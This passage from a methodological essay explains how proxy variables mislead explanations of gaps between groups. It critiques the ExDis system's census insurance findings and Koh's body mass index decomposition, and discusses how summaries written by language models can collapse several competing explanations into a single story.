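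The type of error partly explains this pattern. Noise hides some of what the missing variable explains, so a more precise measure of skill or knee damage should explain more. The error in health costs differed systematically between the groups, which made the difference in illness look smaller than it was.

Checks on the existing data would have given clear warning in some cases and little or none in others. The risk score passed the obvious test, a comparison of predicted with actual costs. But the records used by the algorithm already included diagnoses, so comparing diagnoses at equal scores would have revealed the problem without any new data. The pneumonia data, by contrast, did not record intensive care. Radiologists' grades left 91% of the pain gap unexplained, which was a reason to look further but did not show whether the cause was in the knee. With only wages and schooling, an economist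 could have found that wages rose with schooling at different rates in the two groups, but not that their skills differed at equal schooling. Nobody could have tested a claim about muscle with creatinine values alone.

These four cases can't show how often explanations based on proxies fail, because they aren't a random sample of such explanations. They are well known largely because measuring the missing variable changed a conclusion or started an argument. A study that found the proxy had been fine would probably have attracted less attention.

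The two cases also differed in what remained in dispute. The number of chronic conditions at a given risk score is no longer much disputed, but economists still disagree about the AFQT nearly three decades after the first estimates. The health-cost finding depended only on an agreed record of illness. To settle the wage finding, economists would have to agree on what the test measures, whether to adjust for schooling and whether discrimination had already affected the scores. More test scores would not settle the last two questions.

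### A validation subsample for the clinic

The clinic analyst can measure the missing variable in a validation subsample, a randomly chosen part of the dataset, rather than examining everyone. She would draw 50 people from each group, have all 100 examined in the same way, and compare each person's illness with their number of visits.

The three situations that looked identical in her original data would now look different:

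| | Average illness, A and B | Visits at equal illness | Scatter in visits at equal illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 6 and 4 | Same in both groups | None |
| Shifted count | 6 and 6 | 2 fewer in group B | None |
| Noisy count | 6 and 4 | Same on average | Variance of 0.2 |

The third column gives the shortfall d, and the last gives the reliability r, because the total variance of visits within each group is 1. She can put both into the formula from the sensitivity analysis, (2 ÷ r) × (2 − d), and use the full dataset for everything else. If visits turn out to be a noisy count with no shortfall, r is 0.8 and illness explains 5 points. With 100 examinations, that estimate would be accurate to within about 0.6 of a point. Halving the uncertainty about the shortfall, from about 0.2 of a visit to 0.1, would require four times as many people, or 200 per group.

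The random sample has to be drawn from the full list of people in the dataset, not from those who turn up at the clinic. Refusals could also bias the sample. Suppose half of group B live near the clinic and miss no visits, while the other half live far away and miss 4 each, so the average shortfall is 2. If only those nearby agree to an examination, the analyst will find no shortfall and wrongly conclude that illness explains the gap. She should therefore send the examiner to people's homes or workplaces, and compare the visit counts of those who accept and those who refuse.

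She also needs an examination that doesn't favour either group. The theory of construct validity can help her defend the claim that she has this, but not prove it. She could check the examination's results against a second measurement, as Obermeyer and colleagues checked diagnoses against laboratory results.

The wage dispute also suggests that, before anyone is examined, the analyst and her critics should agree on what counts as illness, which other features to adjust for, and what results would change their minds. For example, they might agree that she may write "illness explains most of the gap" only if illness explains more than 2.5 points throughout the range of uncertainty. With a reliability of 0.8 and a measured shortfall of half a visit, illness would explain about 3.8 points, give or take half a point, so she could write the sentence. With a measured shortfall of one visit, the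 estimate would be exactly 2.5 points, and she would have to examine more people or drop the word "most".

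## How readers are misled and how to word the finding

Few authors choose a word like "most" with that much care, and readers usually see the sentence without the calculation behind it. ExDis is a system that searches a dataset for explanations of a gap between groups. Its developers have published their tables, prose and slides, so a reader can trace a finding from the numbers to the advice.

*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) describes how ExDis works. The user names an outcome and two groups, and divides the features into those that people cannot change, such as age, and those that they can, such as years of experience. The user also supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which features may affect which others. ExDis uses the fixed features to find subgroups that make up at least 5% of the data. In each subgroup, it looks for the changeable feature whose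 estimated effect on the outcome differs most between the two groups. The estimated effect is the difference in average outcome between people with the feature and people without it, after adjusting for the common causes in the graph.

One application of ExDis used 1,420,652 records from seven states in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to study health insurance. Of people in manual occupations such as cleaning, farming and construction, 78.6% had insurance, compared with 91.5% of everyone in the dataset. In all five subgroups that ExDis reported, the explanation was having no personal earnings. In the largest subgroup, people born in the US, having no earnings lowered the chance of insurance by 3.46 percentage points for manual workers but raised it by 1.36 points for "all occupations".

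A reader could easily overestimate how much of the gap earnings explain. The ExDis score is the difference between the two effects, here 3.46 + 1.36 = 4.82 points. The coverage gap in this subgroup happens to be 88.97 − 84.11 = 4.86 points, so earnings appear to explain 99% of it. But the effects apply only to people without earnings. If these are 10% of manual workers and 50% of everyone, the effects contribute 0.10 × 3.46 + 0.50 × 1.36 ≈ 1.0 point to the gap, or about a fifth of it. They would contribute 4.82 points only if nobody in either group earned anything.

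### Signs and averages that conflict

The signs in the main table match the text within the subgroups. For the whole dataset, the main table conflicts with the paper's appendix, although both cover the same feature and the same two groups.

| Effect of having no earnings, in percentage points | Manual workers | "All occupations" |
|---|---|---|
| US-born people | −3.46 | +1.36 |
| Whole dataset, main table | −8.02 | −3.63 |
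| Whole dataset, appendix | −2.65 | +1.98 |

Blau and Fariha point out that having no earnings lowers coverage in the dataset as a whole (−3.63) but raises it in every subgroup, and they use contrasts like this one to argue for a separate explanation for each subgroup. If the correct figure is +1.98, the whole dataset has the same pattern as the subgroups, and this example no longer supports their argument. Blau, Youngmann and colleagues (2026) kept −3.63 in the published version.

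The appendix figure of +1.98 points for the overall effect of having no earnings is more believable than −3.63. US-born people make up 76% of the dataset. If the effect is +1.36 points for them, it would have to be about −19 points for everyone else to give an overall effect of −3.63, but only about +4 points to give +1.98. Adjusted effects don't have to average out exactly, but no effect of having no earnings in any of the tables is close to −19.

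The coverage rates are also inconsistent. If 88.97% of US-born people have insurance, then 99.7% of everyone else would have to be insured for the rate in the whole dataset to reach 91.58%, but the paper's introduction gives a rate of 84% for non-natives. For white Spanish speakers in the South, the coverage gap between manual workers and the whole group is 23 points in the published table but 9 points in the appendix.

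These conflicts don't prove that the effects within the subgroups are wrong. The developers have released their code, so anyone could rerun it before quoting the finding.

### Who has an occupation but no earnings

Even if the subgroup effects are right, a reader still has to ask how a manual worker can have no earnings. According to the Census Bureau's *About Occupation*, the survey records an occupation for everyone aged 15 or over who has worked in the past five years, using the last job of anyone who is out of work. Earnings cover only the past 12 months, according to a list of the survey's 2018 variables at IPUMS, an archive of census data. So a roofer who lost his job two years ago or retired three years ago counts as a manual worker with no earnings. Somebody who works unpaid on a family farm does too.

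Blau and Fariha call the comparison group "all occupations", but it is the entire dataset. The survey leaves occupation blank for children under 16, and for people outside the labour force who last worked more than five years ago or never worked. These people cannot be in the manual group, but they are in the comparison group unless somebody removed them. The size of the dataset suggests that nobody did. Its 1.42 million records are about 1% of the more than 140 million people in the seven states, which is roughly the share that the survey's yearly public file covers.

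The people with "no earnings" in the comparison group therefore probably include long-retired people, students who have never had a job and stay-at-home parents. Retired people usually have Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, and they keep it whether or not they work.

This difference in who has no earnings could produce the opposite signs. Suppose that in every occupation 90% of people with earnings have insurance, and that 82% of working-age people without earnings do. Among manual workers, coverage is then 8 points lower for those without earnings. In the comparison group, suppose half of the people without earnings are pensioners, all with Medicare. Coverage among people without earnings is then (100 + 82) ÷ 2 = 91%, so having no earnings appears to raise coverage by 1 point. But among working-age people, the gap is 8 points in both groups.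 Adjusting for age could remove much of this effect, but the paper does not list the 25 features it used.

"No earnings" would then be a proxy for job loss in one group and for retirement in the other. Illness was not recorded in the clinic example, but this survey does record when people last worked, whether they attend school, and how much they receive from pensions and Social Security. It also distinguishes seven kinds of insurance, including employer insurance, Medicare, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. None of the insurance results separates them.

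An analyst could repeat the comparison among people under 65 who have worked in the past five years, using employer insurance as the outcome. If having no earnings lowered coverage by about the same amount in both groups, the opposite signs would have come from the makeup of the comparison group. If the signs still differed, the finding would be much stronger.

Blau and Fariha also ran an exhaustive search for the highest-scoring set of explanations. The top explanation, for US-born people in the South, was that they "didn't report absence from work" and had not attended school in the past three months. This raised coverage by 9.58 points for manual workers and lowered it by 4.22 points for everyone. In the 2018 variable list, the possible answers to the question about absence from work are "Yes", "No" and "Did not report". If the feature is that last code, part of this explanation is that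 people did not answer the question.

### A feature read as a lever

ExDis looks for explanations only among the changeable features, so that its findings can suggest corrective measures. But a feature counts as changeable if people's values for it can change, whether or not changing them would affect the outcome.

Another application used a worldwide survey of software developers, in which data and business analysts earned more than back-end developers. For white heterosexual analysts whose parents attended secondary school, hoping to become a manager within five years raised annual pay by an estimated $154,024. That is more than the $129,749 that analysts in this subgroup earned on average. The hope itself is unlikely to have raised their pay. It could be a proxy for seniority or for living in a country with high salaries, or well-paid analysts may hope for promotion because they are already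 close to it.

A finding from a health survey would make even worse advice. Among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had told them to exercise, not smoking was associated with a 21-point higher chance of often feeling nervous for men and a 14-point lower chance for everyone else. If readers took this as cause and effect, they would conclude that nervous men should take up smoking. But some of the non-smokers may have quit after a heart attack, which would also make them nervous. Readers will reject this advice because it is absurd, but they are less likely to question a link between earnings and insurance, which sounds reasonable.

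In the conference slides *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, Blau, Youngmann and colleagues (2026) conclude from another insurance result that "a national policy hurts somebody." Among people who were not US natives, earning between $25,000 and $55,000 raised coverage by 2 points for manual workers and lowered it by 1 point for everyone.

That doesn't follow, even if earnings do affect insurance. The calculation compares people in the income bracket with everyone outside it, both richer and poorer. Suppose that among both manual workers and the comparison group, coverage is 70% below the bracket, 80% in it and 90% above it. If three-quarters of the manual workers outside the bracket are below it, their average coverage is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 90 = 75%, so being in the bracket appears to raise coverage by 5 points. If three-quarters of the comparison group outside the bracket are above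 it, their average is 85%, so being in the bracket appears to lower coverage by 5 points. The effects have opposite signs although income and insurance have the same relationship in both groups. If that relationship is causal, a policy that lifted people from below the bracket into it would raise their coverage by 10 points in both groups.

The causal graph doesn't protect a reader from such mistakes, because it is an assumption that the user supplies. In the default graph, every changeable feature affects the outcome, so the arrow from earnings to insurance is there before anyone looks at the data. The estimates also depend on the assumption that, after adjustment, people with and without the feature are as comparable as if it had been assigned at random. Blau and Fariha tried four graphs and found that they led to largely similar explanations. This suggests that the choice between those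 four matters little, but if all of them lack the same variable, their agreement is no evidence that the omission is harmless. Blau and Fariha acknowledge that the quality of the graph can affect the explanations.

### A group pattern read as a group trait

Among the US-born, 84% of manual workers have insurance, compared with 89% of everyone. The difference is 5 people in every 100, so it describes very few individual manual workers. It would be a misreading to conclude that manual workers generally go without insurance.

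The mistake is harder to avoid when a decomposition credits a gap to a difference in relationships. Koh's comparison of body mass index in British and American men, with gut bacteria as the features, divides the gap into a composition effect and a structure effect. Let f be the model fitted to country A and g the model fitted to country B. Then

composition effect = average of (f + g) ÷ 2 in A − average of (f + g) ÷ 2 in B,

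structure effect = the average of f − g in A and the average of f − g in B, added together and halved.

The composition effect is the part of the gap due to the two countries' different bacteria, and the structure effect is the part due to the different models. Koh carefully asks how much of the gap is "associated with" each. But a reader who learns that most of a gap is a structure effect may conclude that British and American bodies respond differently to the same bacteria.

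An invented example shows why she shouldn't. Suppose that in both countries every extra 100 calories a day adds half a point to a man's body mass index, and that men in country A eat 200 calories a day more than men in country B. The gap is then 1 point. If the bacteria are unrelated to calories, the model for A predicts 1 point more than the model for B for any given set of bacteria, so the structure effect is 1 point and the composition effect is 0. If instead one kind of bacteria increases by one unit for every 100 calories, men in A have 2 more units of it. Each unit predicts half a point more, so the composition effect is 1 point and the structure effect is 0. The men's bodies work in the same way in both cases, and only how closely the bacteria track calorie intake differs.

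A large composition effect would also need careful interpretation, because the bacteria may be proxies. For example, manufacturers add *Bifidobacterium*, a genus (a group of related species), to some yoghurts and probiotic supplements. The amount in a man's gut could reflect his diet, his age or whether he has recently taken antibiotics, and a dataset that records bacteria but not meals cannot show which. If *Bifidobacterium* is only a marker of a diet that keeps men slim, giving them more of it might not affect their weight.

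The figure for a single genus also depends on how men are paired across the two countries. To divide up the composition effect, the method combines some bacteria from a man in one country with the rest from a man in the other, creating imaginary men. Suppose half the men in each country carry genus P and half carry genus Q. In country A the same men carry both, while in country B the two are unrelated, so only a quarter of men carry both. Carrying both adds 1 point of body mass index, and carrying only one adds nothing. The composition effect is therefore ½ − ¼ = ¼ of a point.

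Pairing the carriers in A with men in B who carry Q attributes the whole quarter-point to P. Pairing them with men in B who carry P attributes it all to Q, and random pairing splits it equally. Koh chooses the pairing that alters the data least when features are switched between countries. This rule is sensible, and the total composition effect is the same whichever pairing is used. But in this example, a reader who saw the whole effect attributed to P might think P is more common in A, when it is equally common in both countries.

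### "Explained" read as justified

In ordinary English, people often explain a difference to excuse it. A manager who reads that visits "explain" 80% of the clinic's 5-point gap may decide that 4 of those points are justified and only the remaining one needs attention.

If the count really is shifted, the manager would be ignoring four-fifths of the difference between equally ill people, as well as whatever keeps group B away from the clinic.

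Even if visits were a perfect measure of illness, the manager would need to know why group A was sicker before deciding whether the gap was acceptable. Damp housing would be a reason for the council to act, whereas a difference in age might not be. Economists faced the same problem in the wage dispute, because a gap in test scores may itself partly result from discrimination. People can also agree on every cause and still disagree about what is fair. Someone might accept that low pay accounts for the whole gap in insurance and still think cleaners should be insured.

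An analyst can prevent some of this misunderstanding by avoiding the word "explain". The sentence "Two extra visits correspond to 4 of the 5 points" uses the same arithmetic but sounds much less like an excuse.

### Many accounts, one story

Language models increasingly write the sentence that reports a finding. The ExDis system, for example, uses GPT-4o mini to put its findings into everyday language. In their demonstration paper, *ExDis*, Blau, Youngmann and colleagues (2026) say the system will help policymakers recognise the causes of a disparity and take "targeted corrective measures".

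McCormick's propositions show that very different mechanisms can produce the same data. McCormick uses the term "narrative collapse" for when several incompatible accounts fit the evidence, but the output is a single story, a ranked list or a polished summary that people naturally read as more settled than it is. Scientists also settle on one story too early, but McCormick worries that language models make such stories quick and easy to produce in large numbers.

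Listing several possible causes is not enough to avoid the problem. In McCormick's view, a list has to preserve which accounts exclude each other, which assumptions each one needs, which conclusions hold under all of them, and what evidence would tell them apart. At the clinic, a language model might write:

> Group A's higher scores may reflect greater illness, better access to care, measurement error or a combination of these.

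This sounds cautious but meets none of the four conditions. A better summary would be:

> Group A makes 2 more visits on average, and each visit is associated with 2 more points. If equally ill people in both groups visit equally often, illness explains at least 4 of the 5 points. If people in group B make 2 fewer visits than equally ill people in group A, illness explains none of them. Examining 50 people from each group would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

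The second summary is longer, but readers learn from it what is known and what to do next. McCormick recommends that software present its findings this way.

ExDis suggests that the main loss of information may occur before the language model writes anything. For each finding, GPT-4o mini receives only one subgroup, one feature and two effects. Retirement, job loss and the choice of comparison group have already been left out, so even a perfectly faithful paraphrase would mislead readers. Passing on these alternatives would help more than improving the prose.

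McCormick says that how often narrative collapse happens is an empirical question, and he expects the rate to depend on the model, the prompt, the software, the task and the users. Only an experiment could show whether current models usually give a single answer and whether readers believe it.

The clinic data would make a good test because they are known to fit three explanations. A researcher could give language models the averages, slopes and scatter, ask why the groups differ, and count how many answers attribute the gap to illness without adding that this holds only if equally ill people visit equally often. She should vary the question, since asking for "the main cause" invites a single answer. She would also have to show the answers to readers, because narrative collapse depends on how people read the output. She could ask them, for example, how far the gap would shrink if the two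 groups were equally ill.

### One finding at three strengths

The insurance finding can serve as an example of how to match the wording to the evidence. The weakest version describes a pattern in the data:

> Among US-born people whose current or most recent job was manual, those with no earnings in the past year were 3.5 percentage points less likely to have health insurance than those with earnings, after adjusting for the features listed below. Among all US-born people in the survey, including those who had not worked for years, people with no earnings were 1.4 points more likely to be insured.

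To publish this finding, the analyst needs consistent tables, a list of the features she adjusted for, and a check on who is in each group. She doesn't need a theory of why the pattern exists. The wording uses "less likely" and "more likely" instead of "lowers" and "raises", because people tend to read those verbs as causal claims. It also names the comparison group in full, because the label "all occupations" doesn't show that the group includes people with no occupation.

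Readers can also be misled when a difference in percentage points is reported as a percentage. Blau and Fariha describe coverage of 65% as "19% lower" than 84%, but it is 19 percentage points lower, or 23% lower. A reader who took "19% lower" literally would calculate coverage of 68% instead of 65%.

A stronger version interprets the proxy:

> Manual workers with no earnings have usually lost a job recently, but people with no earnings in the population as a whole are more often retired. This accounts for most of the difference between the two patterns.

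Here the analyst has to use the survey's existing columns to count how many people without earnings in each group are retired, studying or recently out of work. She should then repeat the comparison among working-age people with recent jobs. The two effects are 4.8 points apart in the original result, so if "most" means more than half, the difference should fall below 2.4 points. She should also check the type of insurance, because if her interpretation is right, the extra coverage in the comparison group should come largely from Medicare. If it comes from employers instead, her interpretation is probably wrong, even if the difference shrinks.

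This version still makes no claim about what would happen to a person whose earnings changed. The strongest version does:

> When manual workers lose their jobs, they become less likely to have health insurance.

The survey's public file has one set of answers per person, so the analyst cannot use it to compare the same worker before and after losing a job. That would take data that follow people over time, and the analyst would also need a reason to think that workers who lost their jobs would otherwise have kept their insurance as often as workers who stayed employed. One possibility is to compare workers at factories that closed with similar workers at factories that stayed open, and to check that coverage was moving in parallel in both groups before the closures. The sentence gives no number because the 3.5-point figure cannot be used there. That figure compares different people at one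 time, and some of those without earnings had retired or worked unpaid.

Even this evidence would support only a claim about losing a job, which takes away both wages and an employer's insurance plan. It would not show that replacing the wages would restore the coverage. To learn that, a policymaker would need a study of people who received the money but not the job.
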